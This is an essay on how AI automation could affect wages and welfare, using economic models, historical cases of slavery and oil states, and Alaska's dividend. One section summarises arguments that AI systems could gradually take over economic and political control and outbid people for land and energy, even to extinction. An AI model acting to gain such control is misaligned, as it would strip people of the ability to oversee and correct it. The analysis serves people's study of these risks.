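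The cost of machine work depends on how much compute a job takes and the price of each unit. Suppose a machine needs 20 units, at 2 dollars each, to do an hour of human work. That hour costs 40 dollars, which sets the wage ceiling. Three years later, better software does the same work with 2.5 units, which would cost 5 dollars at the old price. But if other uses of compute have become so valuable that firms now pay 8 dollars a unit, the cost and the wage ceiling are both 20 dollars. At 16 dollars a unit, the ceiling would still be 40 dollars.

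So far, the cost of a given level of performance has been falling much faster than in this example. In *Economic impact of AI*, the research group Epoch AI reports that it has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023 on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a five- to tenfold fall each year. They also point out that much of the progress on such tests has come from using more expensive models, so the newest kinds of machine work may not be cheap. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, but *Our latest work*, also from Epoch AI, reports that demand for chips still exceeds supply.

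### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises the AI company Anthropic, works out in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) where wages would settle if machines could do everything. He assumes that for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute could do it as well as a person, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). This includes physical work, since computers can control machinery. He also assumes that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

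Restrepo then separates essential work, which he calls bottleneck work, from supplementary work. An economy cannot grow indefinitely without more essential work, such as producing energy or delivering goods. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows. His tentative examples of supplementary work include hospitality, crafts and academic economics.

In the model, machines eventually do at least some of every essential job, even the jobs people are relatively good at. If only people made deliveries, the number of deliveries would stop growing while the rest of the economy expanded, because the number of people is fixed. The price of deliveries would then rise until it became profitable to use compute for them too.

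From then on, a worker is worth the compute that the worker saves. In the simplest case, where all work is essential, output tends to

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *nq*)

*Q* is the total amount of compute, *A* is the output from one unit of it, *n* is the number of workers, and *q* is the compute needed to do one worker's job. Each worker earns *Aq*. People who can do several jobs earn most in the job that would take the most compute to do.

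Workers in supplementary jobs that machines have not taken over earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, because firms would automate the work if wages reached that level. According to Restrepo, firms leave these jobs to people because the large supply of workers keeps pay too low to make automation worthwhile.

The model also implies that labour's share of income tends to zero as compute grows. Suppose each of 100 workers does work that would take one unit of compute, and each unit of compute produces one unit of output. If the economy has 100 units of compute, output is 200 and workers receive half of it. With 900 units, they receive a tenth, and with 9,900 they receive 1 per cent. Each worker's pay is the same in all three cases. But Restrepo concludes that "we would not be missed", because in the last case output would fall by only 1 per cent if all 100 stopped working.

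### When wages would stay high

Wages in Restrepo's model stay positive as long as an extra unit of compute still produces something of value, and they are high for people whose work takes a lot of compute to copy. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if compute and human skill were the only scarce resources.

If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they did before, they would earn their old wages. A competitive economy puts people where they add most to output, so the jobs they left must have been worth at least as much. This result holds only for workers as a group. Someone with a skill that machines can copy cheaply could still end up much worse off.

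How suddenly workers lose pay depends on whether compute or software is limiting automation. If firms know how to automate a job but lack the compute, the change is gradual. Total wages keep rising, although each group of workers goes through periods of falling pay. If compute is plentiful but the software is missing, firms automate each job as soon as the software is ready. Workers in the remaining jobs may earn a great deal, because the economy needs more of their essential work and nobody else can do it. Once their job is automated, their wage drops at once to the cost of the compute that does the same work.

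Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy where AI replaces only some workers. The people it replaces, such as translators or routine coders, earn less as AI gets cheaper. Pay for those it does not replace, such as doctors and teachers, rises in line with total output, and pay for the engineers needed to build AI rises even more. A company with a monopoly on AI would charge more for it, which would slow the fall in replaced workers' wages but also reduce total output.

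*The economics of transformative AI* summarises a talk in which the economist Anton Korinek argues that automation probably raises wages until it passes some threshold, after which they collapse. Early gains may therefore be a poor guide to what happens later. Korinek adds that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. It did so in the past because people were the scarce input.

### The case for wages below subsistence

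Restrepo's result about total wages does not hold if other resources are scarce, and the case for very low wages starts from that scarcity. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below the cost of staying alive by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125.

Barnett uses a standard formula for output. With invented exponents, it could be

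*Y* = *T* × *L*^0.5 × *K*^0.3 × *N*^0.2

*T* is the level of technology, *L* is labour (human and machine), *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *N* is land and other natural resources. The wage is what one more worker adds to output. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 and nothing else changes, the wage falls to 10 per cent of its old level. Barnett worries that this could happen in the short run, because companies can add computers much faster than railways.

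If capital also grows 100-fold, the wage recovers to about 40 per cent of its original level. It cannot recover fully without better technology, because the same land now has to support far more production. In this example, technology would have to be two and a half times as good as before.

Barnett thinks technology may well improve that fast for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth is therefore very likely to end eventually, but this calculation is little help in forecasting 2125. His odds for the next century depend on how soon land or energy becomes scarce, or on whether AI reaches the limits of technology unusually quickly.

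In an economy without machines that can replace workers, very low wages eventually recover because, as Adam Smith described, poverty kills labourers' children until workers become scarce. If machines can replace the people who die, the deaths no longer raise wages. The lower limit on wages then becomes the cost of running a machine, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

### Cheap machines do not always mean low wages

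Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that a worker's wage need not fall even if a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can do a day's valuable work, buyers will bid up its price until it is no longer cheap. The robot's owner and the power company will then earn more.

Adding robots is then like adding people. If a country doubles its population and also doubles its buildings and tools, wages stay about the same. Wages fall if there is less land per person, which is Barnett's condition. Trammell thinks this effect is weak today because only a small share of income goes to natural resources. That may change in an economy with far more machines.

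Wages can also fall when land is plentiful, because firms may stop buying equipment for their staff and buy robots that work alone instead. As robots become more productive, firms shift more of their spending to them. In the simplest version of Trammell's model, with equipment and labour equally important, doubling the return on robots cuts spending on staff equipment by three-quarters and halves the wage. Wages can still rise if the technology that helps people improves as fast as the robots do.

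In a comment on Trammell's post, Barnett wrote that its conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own. The main disagreement is therefore about how likely those conditions are. Restrepo also considers scarce land and argues that income from wages and land together would still rise. Someone who owned a farm could benefit from that rise, but a tenant would receive none of the extra rent.

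### Comparative advantage

Another common reply to predictions of low wages is comparative advantage, the principle that trade benefits both sides even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one, so the person should cook.

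But the person's hour is still worth only a tenth of the machine's. If the machine rents for 2 dollars an hour, the person can earn at most 20 cents. Barnett's answer to the argument is that even if comparative advantage guarantees people a job, it doesn't guarantee a wage they could live on.

If compute is scarce and the machine rents for 200 dollars an hour, the same cook can earn 20. Comparative advantage determines which job the person should take, and the scarcity of compute largely determines what that job pays.

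### Demand for human service

Some customers may want a person even when a machine is better. Restrepo doubts this preference would protect many wages. He imagines a perfect AI therapist that never tires, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best diagnosis because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, enough compute can make up for any such preference.

That argument is persuasive where customers want a result, such as a cure, but less so where they are partly paying for the person, as at a live concert. If no amount of compute would satisfy the audience, the cost of a machine does not limit the singer's fee. People also tend to spend more on such services as other goods become cheap. But most income in Restrepo's model goes to the owners of compute, so many workers' wages would depend on how much human service those owners wanted.

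### The comparison with horses

People who expect wages to collapse often point to horses. Early railways made horses more useful, because goods still had to reach the station. Cars, lorries and tractors later took over nearly all the work horses had done, and far fewer horses were kept. Horses could still pull loads, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

Critics reply that people, unlike horses, can learn new work and use new machines, as farm workers did when they learned to drive tractors. This helps workers only as long as tractors need drivers. Critics also argue that engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything, while AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and only slightly ahead at others, which leaves people something to specialise in. But horses could find food, heal from injuries and breed, which engines could not, and these advantages did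 not save most of their jobs.

The comparison is also right about how quickly replacements can arrive. A person takes about twenty years to grow up and train, whereas a company with enough compute can start another copy of an AI system in minutes. Hume's slave owners weighed the cost of rearing a child against the price of buying an adult, but a copied worker needs no rearing.

But unlike horses, people can own the machines and spend the income on one another's services. Horses also had owners who decided whether to feed them and whether to breed more, which made their position closer to an enslaved person's than to a free worker's. A replacement floor protected a horse while its work was worth more than its keep. After that, its owner could sell it for slaughter. Low wages alone would not give anyone that power over a free person.

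### How much paid work can AI do?

In late 2026, AI can do much more paid work than it could a year earlier, but far from all of it. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's model Fable 5. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than the previous version's.

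The wage ceiling depends on the cost of each project a client accepts, including the cost of failed attempts. The index's makers allowed Fable 5 up to 150 dollars per project. If it spent the full amount each time, 100 projects would cost 15,000 dollars and produce about 16 acceptable ones, at roughly 950 dollars per acceptable project. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, that figure would be about 360 dollars. The client would also have to pay someone to identify the acceptable projects. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges, they approved two to three times as many projects from two recent models as human judges did.

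Jobs that take people longer are not necessarily safer, since the center found that AI's success rate did not fall on longer projects. AI needed only minutes for some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but it failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. The index covers only work that people can deliver online, so it excludes jobs like nursing and plumbing. Epoch AI also tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

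Compute is still scarce compared with human labour. The world has several billion workers, while Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the best models, or billions using efficient open ones. But the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and at that rate even 33 million would become more than three billion in three years.

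The effect on jobs is harder to see. In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five said that AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. This shows that some people are losing tasks, but not how many have lost jobs or pay. Restrepo's model predicts that labour's share of income will fall, but such a fall would not show this either, because the share can fall while wages rise if other income rises faster.

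### How far does the plantation comparison go?

On a sugar estate, cheap replacement workers could make it profitable to drive people harder, but a cheap machine removes that profit. In the example at the start, an hour of forced labour would be worth at most 5 dollars after three years. An owner who spent 80 dollars a day on a person's keep would need at least sixteen hours of work a day to break even, before paying any guards. People might still enslave others for sex or power, but the financial motive behind plantations, convict leases and indentures would largely disappear.

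Overwork could get worse before then. In the example, a person would have to work eight hours a day in the second year and sixteen in the third, even though no one would be forcing them. Employers competing with machines might also demand more from their remaining staff, as plantation managers in Fiji did when sugar prices fell. Workers could leave, but other jobs might pay just as badly.

Once nobody needs human workers, the main dangers to people are neglect and the loss of resources. No employer loses money when an unemployed person goes hungry or dies. Unemployed people also have little power to strike. Tennessee's free miners helped end convict leasing by making it expensive, but a company that runs on machines could ignore a walkout.

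People could also be priced out of what they need to live. Barnett imagines so many AI systems competing for land that food becomes too expensive for anyone living on wages. Jamaican planters did not need rough ground for cane, so they let enslaved people farm it. If data centres or solar farms could use any land profitably, poor people might have nowhere to grow food, even without anyone wishing them harm.

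Owning part of the machine economy would protect people from much of this. In the example with 9,900 units of compute, one unit earns as much as one worker, so a worker who owned one would have twice the income of a worker who owned none. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that most people could become much better off while wages collapsed, because wages are only one source of income. The three founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But Trammell also expects most people to live mainly on investments or redistribution after full automation, even if wages stay high.

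Barnett warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, but many people have no investments to lose. A slave owner had some reason to feed a person who owned nothing, as long as that person could work. If a machine does a free person's work for less than the cost of their food, and they have no property, they would have to depend on relatives, charity or the state.

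## How have people fared when nobody needed their work?

People who could no longer work on a plantation depended on an owner who gained nothing by feeding them. When Britain abolished slavery in 1834, the officials calculating the owners' compensation classed 30,088 people as "aged, diseased, or otherwise noneffective", according to Higman. This was about 4.5 per cent of the enslaved people in the British Caribbean. The count is probably low, because owners received more money for people whom the officials accepted as workers.

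Owners also kept many old and disabled people at work. Phillips (1949), in *A Jamaica Slave Plantation*, describes a 1794 list of the 528 people at Worthy Park, the sugar estate that had just bought so many captives. Only six of the estate's 31 watchmen were able-bodied. One had a broken back, and others were lame or partly blind. A woman listed as Blind Olive helped to look after the new arrivals. Although 74 people were fifty or older, the managers had excused only thirteen people from all work because of age or illness. Nine of the thirteen were between 70 and 85, and the other four were invalids aged 14 to 35.

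A light task gave an owner some reason to keep feeding a person, but the work was often hard. *They are ultimately to feel the benefit of change* (McMillan, 2023) examines complaints that disabled people brought to the protectors of slaves. In Demerara, Louis, who had one arm, had to carry timber through the bush, and Nelson, who had one leg, had to cut grass. Their owners had both men locked up and flogged when they fell short. Sancho was partly blind, and his manager admitted sending him to the fields because he was "troublesome" and drank. The protector referred Nelson's and Sancho's cases to the criminal courts, but only asked Louis's owner to be considerate.

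Old people's work became more valuable when planters ran short of workers. Livesay (2025), in *Elder Protest in Jamaican Slavery*, finds that Jamaican planters drove elders harder than ever as Britain moved to end the slave trade in 1807. Elders who had expected to stop doing heavy labour had to continue. Some ran away, refused to work or took their grievances to court. Others claimed to remember the earthquake of 1692 and used their age to demand more restraint from their owners.

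In the American South, large plantations could use old enslaved people to cook, nurse the sick and mind children. A farmer with five or six enslaved workers had less use for the old, and about a quarter of enslaved people lived on holdings of fewer than ten. Doddington's *Self-interest, Slavery, and the Exploitation of Elderly Slaves in the American South* shows that owners of modest means often sold, freed or abandoned old people. In South Carolina, Marcus Tuttle abandoned Burrell, a blind man of about seventy, on a public road as he left the state. A neighbour, John Hood, took Burrell in, and the legislature later reimbursed Hood. James Watkins's mother was seventy and infirm when her owner freed her with an allowance of a peck of corn a week, but she was still glad to be free.

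Relatives sometimes provided the care that owners did not. In 1848 Jane Dougherty, a free woman, asked a Tennessee court to exempt her from the law that required freed people to leave the state. Her elderly mother was still enslaved, and the heirs who owned her would not help. The court let Dougherty stay.

Doddington was looking for cases of abandonment and sale, so his examples cannot show how common either was. *Treatment of One's Slaves, Servants, Animals, and Relatives* (Wahl, 2009) finds many owners in Southern court records who cared for enslaved people in old age. Some owners acted decently even when it cost them money, but an old person could not make sure of having such an owner.

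### Laws against turning people out

In a 1785 act, Barbados legislators complained that some owners drove the old and infirm off their plantations "to beg, steal, or starve" (reproduced in the online collection Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World). After a magistrate's notice, an owner had four days to remove the abandoned person from the streets or face a £5 fine. The magistrate then sent the person back to the same owner. The legislators called the practice inhuman but did not specify how much food or shelter the owner had to provide.

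Jamaica's slave act of 1792 went further and obliged owners to keep people who could no longer work and to supply them with "wholesome necessaries of life". The fine for turning someone out was £10, half of which went to the informer. The act valued an adequate food allowance at 2s 6d a week, or £6 10s a year, so the fine equalled about eighteen months' food. An owner who expected an old woman to live longer than that could save money by turning her out and paying the fine, unless a magistrate fined him again. The act also let parishes raise a tax to support people whose owners had died or left, which guaranteed some of them a minimum living, usually in a workhouse.

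Other laws tried to stop owners from freeing people to avoid supporting them. From 1739 a Barbadian who freed someone had to deposit £50 with the parish, which then paid the freed person £4 a year. By 1783, according to an amending act, owners were avoiding the deposit by transferring people to someone insolvent, who freed them at once. The assembly then made any such grant of freedom void until the parish had the money.

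In 1801 the assembly, citing the rising price of necessities, raised the payment to £300 for a woman and £200 for a man, with yearly support of £18 and £12. But the payment for a woman rose sixfold while her support rose four and a half times, so the change made freedom harder to obtain as well as giving freed people more to live on.

Age limits could also keep people enslaved. According to People Not Property, Pierre Van Cortlandt's 1814 will in New York freed Ishmael, Sib and Abby but not Phillis, who at 48 was too old to be freed legally. Southern states set limits ranging from 35 to 55. These laws spared taxpayers the cost of supporting old people, but they helped the old people only if their owners were able and willing to look after them.

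Emancipation removed the owner's duty in stages. Under the *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*, an employer who discharged an apprentice aged fifty or over, or one too infirm to earn a living, had to support that person until the apprenticeship would have ended. When Barbados ended apprenticeship early, in 1838, its act required estates to keep supplying infirm people with food, clothing and medicine. From August 1839 an estate could stop if the person had a close relative able to pay. If the owner had no money, the parish had to provide support instead.

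### When settlers wanted only the land

Many settlers in Australia and North America wanted only the land, not the labour of the people already living there. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that this made settler colonies different from plantation colonies, because planters needed the people they exploited, while settlers needed the existing inhabitants gone. Wolfe called invasion "a structure not an event" because the settlers stayed. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, distinguishes this drive to eliminate native societies from genocide, though it has often led to genocide. Removal to reserves and forced assimilation could also eliminate native societies.

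Tasmania is one of the clearest cases. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when the British arrived in 1803. The colonists wanted grassland for their sheep, which numbered roughly a million by about 1830. They had little need for Aboriginal workers because Britain sent convicts, more than 70,000 in all. Colonists killed many Aboriginal people, and introduced diseases killed others. Historians still dispute what share died from each.

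In the early 1830s the government moved about 200 Aboriginal survivors to Flinders Island, off the north coast of Tasmania. It gave them food, clothing and housing, but most of them died there, many from chest infections. In 1847 officials took the remaining 47 back to the main island. Other Aboriginal women had been living with seal hunters on nearby islands, and thousands of their descendants live in Tasmania today.

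Wolfe's distinction works less well in northern Australia, where cattle stations relied on Aboriginal stockmen and often paid them mainly in rations. In 1966 a tribunal ruled that stockmen in the Northern Territory must receive equal pay from December 1968. Many stations then cut their Aboriginal workforce, though fences, trucks and helicopters were already replacing stockmen. Families had to leave land where their ancestors had lived and move to towns and government settlements. By then they could claim social security, so most had some income without work, but they had no guaranteed right to stay on the land.

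### Governments that live on oil

A government with enough oil money does not need to tax its citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay on AI by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. The table also includes Norway.

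| | Norway | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 1971 | About 15 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 2010 | About 3 | 9 | 109 |
| Schooling | Free through university | Three modern schools in 1970; almost all young children in school by 2010 | About four in ten children of primary age out of school in 2012 |
| Political rights | Free elections | A ruling sultan and no political parties | The same president since a coup in 1979, with official results above 90 per cent |

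The figures make Equatorial Guinea's record look slightly worse than it was, because it had almost no oil income until the mid-1990s, while Oman had been exporting oil since 1967. Fifteen years of oil money should still have been enough to vaccinate children and build clinics in a country of about a million people, but the president's small circle kept most of the wealth.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. They expect a ruler with oil money to keep it for himself and a few allies unless he fears revolt. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, he faced a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar, and he spent heavily on public services there and elsewhere. Omani citizens gained schools and hospitals but not the power to remove him. Foreign workers, who do much of the country's paid work, had a far weaker claim on these benefits.

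Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. It put much of the oil money into a public fund, now worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. Masi and Ricciuti, in a 2019 study that Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Norway is a limited test of life without labour, because oil provides only about 30 per cent of its government's revenue and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax.

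Some researchers doubt that oil causes neglect or dictatorship. The economists Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte pointed out that a country can depend on oil because war or bad government has destroyed its other industries. Simple comparisons would then make oil look like the cause of poverty that came first. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, some from before they had oil, and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over the industry and began to collect far more of the money.

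The doubters' point about causes applies to one of Drago and Laine's examples, the Democratic Republic of Congo. The country has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet almost three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But most of those minerals are still in the ground, where they bring the government no revenue, and the country has suffered decades of war. Oman and Equatorial Guinea provide better evidence. Their people live very different lives despite similar oil income, so a government whose money doesn't depend on its citizens can neglect them but won't necessarily do so.

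### Pensioners and disabled people in rich democracies

For more than a century, rich democracies have supported large numbers of people without needing their work. They spend an average of about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions. Many also pay disabled people who have never had a job.

Votes explain part of this. Older people vote at high rates, and politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. From 2016 to 2020 the British government froze most working-age benefits while raising the state pension by at least 2.5 per cent a year. But it also exempted the main disability benefits, whose recipients have far fewer votes than pensioners.

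Pensions have also gone to people who could not vote. When Britain began paying them in 1909, most recipients were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918. In 1937–38, Barbados became the first British colony to introduce pensions for the elderly poor, more than a decade before all its adults could vote. It had once fined slave owners for driving old people into the streets. But others could still press for pensions on behalf of people without the vote, and there had been deadly riots in Barbados in 1937.

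Past work gives pensioners a moral claim to support, and governments have often relied on that claim. Britain's first pension law excluded people who had habitually failed to work when they could. Yet what people receive can bear little relation to what they paid in. Ida May Fuller, who received the first monthly Social Security cheque in the United States, paid in $24.75 and collected almost $23,000. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* that contributors had no property right to their benefits, so Congress could change them. People disabled from birth may have paid nothing, but since 1974 a separate federal programme has supported those with little money.

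Family ties broaden support for these payments. A pension spares working people much of the cost of keeping their parents, and most voters expect to grow old themselves. Anyone can also become disabled. The majority therefore have a personal reason to support a minority who cannot work, even if they feel little sympathy for strangers.

Nazi Germany showed what a modern state could do once it rejected the moral case. In 1940 and 1941 it murdered about 70,000 psychiatric patients and disabled people in gas chambers. Doctors chose the victims using forms that recorded what work each person could do, and officials calculated how much money the killings would save. In August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached against the murders. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, neither the old nor soldiers who came home disabled would be safe. Hitler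 halted the gassings later that month, probably in part because of protests by clergy and relatives. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation until the end of the war.

None of the four explanations is enough on its own. Votes and family interest make support for pensioners hard to remove, while moral conviction seems to matter more for people with severe lifelong disabilities. All of this support has relied on other people's work. Pensioners' children pay taxes, staff the hospitals and can go on strike. In a labour-free economy the children would need support too, and nobody in the family would have bargaining power from their work.

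### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI could give every government the incentives of an oil state. In their account, governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money as taxpayers and workers, and because they can affect who holds power by voting or threatening revolt. A government that depends on taxes gains from schools, roads and fair courts because these make citizens more productive. Citizens can then use their income and legal rights to demand more. Companies also look after workers they need, which is why technology firms have offered programmers free meals and laundry.

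If machines did almost all the work, governments would live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems, and educating a child would bring in no extra revenue. Parents might still want human teachers, but somebody would have to pay for the school. Businesses that serve ordinary people would close as their customers lost their wages. The remaining companies would trade with one another, with governments and with rich owners who might want to settle Mars or secure their own position.

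Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than the one they attribute to oil. Oil will eventually run out or lose its value, so rulers such as Saudi Arabia's have a reason to develop other industries. Oil states also need people to run the wells, the offices and the army. AI would not run out and could take over those jobs. Autonomous weapons and better surveillance could protect a ruler from the kind of revolt that helped Omanis. They therefore think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

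In the essay, Drago and Laine say we will know the curse is taking hold when government revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo. In 2022 taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But Norwegians are among the healthiest and richest people in the world, so this measure can show that a government needs its citizens' work less, but not that it has begun to neglect them. Child mortality, school spending and the fairness of elections would be more direct signs of neglect.

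They also fear that a country that taxed AI companies to give everyone an income would fall behind its rivals. The size of that disadvantage depends on how rich the economy becomes. In the earlier example with 9,900 units of compute and 100 workers, a tax of about 1 per cent on the income from compute would replace everyone's wages. The tax would have to be higher if food and land became expensive. A low cost would make it easier to support people but wouldn't ensure that rulers did so, since Equatorial Guinea's rulers could have afforded clinics and didn't provide them.

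Their argument is therefore more convincing about governments' motives than about what would happen to people. Governments would lose one large reason to invest in people, but pensions have survived without that reason, with voters to defend them. The main uncertainty is whether voters would still control a government that did not need its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers or officials.

### Gradual disempowerment

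The intelligence curse assumes that some people remain in charge, at least at first, and stop caring about the rest. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that nearly everyone, including the people at the top, could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden AI takeover or a plot.

The paper first claims that these systems serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human workers, officials and customers to function, so they have to keep people reasonably well and willing to take part. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output pays for labour. The paper says this dependence on people is easy to overlook because "we have never seen its absence".

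AI would weaken both kinds of influence. A company that let AI systems make its decisions could act faster than a rival that waited for human approval, so competition would push firms to hand over control even if their managers disliked it. Young people and employers would invest less in skills they expected machines to take over, which would make the machines even more necessary. People without wages would also have less influence as customers.

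Each system could then make the others worse. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, and the new laws would help them replace more people. A government funded by taxes from AI would have less need to represent its citizens, and could use AI to influence what they believed. Even people who noticed this might find it hard to organise against it.

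In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or public payments but lose control of where the economy is going. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, as Barnett also fears, or the economy stops maintaining the supply chains people need. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

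The pension record is hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems serve people only because the systems need them. Elderly people still receive care after they stop working, and many disabled people receive it without ever having worked. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that this care comes from working voters and human officials, who would both have lost influence in the scenario the paper describes. That reply cannot yet be tested in any rich country, because each still depends on most of its adults.

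People might also use AI to protect themselves. A voter could have an AI adviser as capable as a company's, and use it to follow legislation or find out who was gaining power. The paper argues that making each AI system obey its user would not be enough, because competition would still reward users who handed over more control. This argument is stronger for companies, which can go bankrupt if they fall behind, than for a large democracy with no close rival, which could accept slower growth to keep people in charge.

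Jamaica's sugar economy failed to meet basic human needs for more than a century, yet it kept going because slave ships brought more enslaved people. This is a problem for the view of Kulveit and colleagues, who accept that societies have done terrible things while relying on human labour, but think such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet those needs.

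## What could keep up a welfare floor without demand for labour?

In a labour-free economy, most people would need an income or a supply of necessities that did not depend on wages. The United States gives a rough idea of the cost. It has about 340 million people, and its official poverty line for someone living alone is about $16,000 a year. Paying everyone that much would take $5.4 trillion a year, about a sixth of national output and roughly three-quarters of current federal spending. The net cost would be lower, since richer people could return the money in tax.

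No country pays all its residents that much without conditions. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a much smaller sum every year since 1982, which makes it the best existing example of a welfare floor that doesn't depend on work.

### Alaska's dividend

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into an investment fund. The first deposit, in February 1977, was $734,000. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC, 2026) valued the fund at $91.9 billion in June 2026, about $124,000 for each resident. The state can spend the fund's income, but it may not spend the principal without another constitutional amendment.

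The legislature's first plan paid long-standing residents more than newcomers, and the US Supreme Court struck it down. Everyone eligible, including children, therefore receives the same amount. State law sets the total payout at half of 21 per cent of the fund's net income over the last five years, divided equally among recipients. If five years' income came to $22.3 billion, the payout would be $2.34 billion, or $3,900 for each of 600,000 people.

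The dividend has clearly reduced poverty. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) estimates that it cut the number of poor Alaskans by 20 to 40 per cent, using census records corrected for children's dividends that the official statistics miss. Without the dividend, up to 15 per cent of Alaska's children would have lived in poor families instead of 10 per cent, and the poverty rate among rural Indigenous Alaskans would have been 28 per cent instead of less than 22. A University of Alaska survey, reported by Alaska Business, also found that babies weighed slightly more at birth, especially those of low-income mothers, and that fewer three-year-olds were obese.

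*Rent dividends reduce poverty and inequality* quotes Jones and Marinescu (2022), who found that "the dividend had no effect on employment". The payment may be too small to live on, so the finding is weak evidence of how a full income would affect employment. The common objection that free money stops recipients working would hardly matter in an economy without labour.

The dividend's weakness is that politicians can cut it. In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker, facing a budget crisis after oil prices fell, vetoed about half of it, which reduced each person's payment to $1,022. One serving and two former legislators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that the constitution protects the money going into the fund but not the income coming out, which is "subject to normal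 appropriation and veto budgetary processes". Bill Wielechowski, the senator who argued the case, told the Juneau Empire that the governor and legislature could now ignore a law that required the payments.

Voters did object. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship promising full dividends. But the legislature still controlled the money, and the 2019 payment was $1,606, well below the formula amount. In 2026 the legislature set the dividend at $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026) estimates that the formula would have produced roughly $3,900, which means a family of four received about $10,800 less than it would have under the formula. Keithley campaigns for larger dividends, but the estimate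 follows from the formula set in law.

Most of the money went to public services instead. The state has no income tax or general sales tax, and Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that the fund now supplies about two-thirds of its unrestricted revenue. The state is withdrawing $4.0 billion for the year that began in July 2026, or about $6,700 per recipient, and the October payments amounted to less than a fifth of that. Poor people also benefit from schools and roads, but the cut was a very unequal way to pay for them, because losing $2,700 takes 18 per cent of a $15,000 income and little more than 1 per cent of a $200,000 one.

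Alaska has some of the protections that indentured workers had. Outside auditors check the fund's accounts, and the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* lists every dividend from 1982 to 2024, so nobody can hide a cut. Since 2017, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*, applying for the dividend has also registered people to vote. But the legislature decides how much to pay and also wants the money for other things. If it departs from the formula, there is no automatic consequence like Trinidad's ban on new workers after too many deaths, and recipients cannot sue for the difference. The law also excludes many people in prison for felonies, who generally cannot vote to change it.

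### A public stake in AI companies

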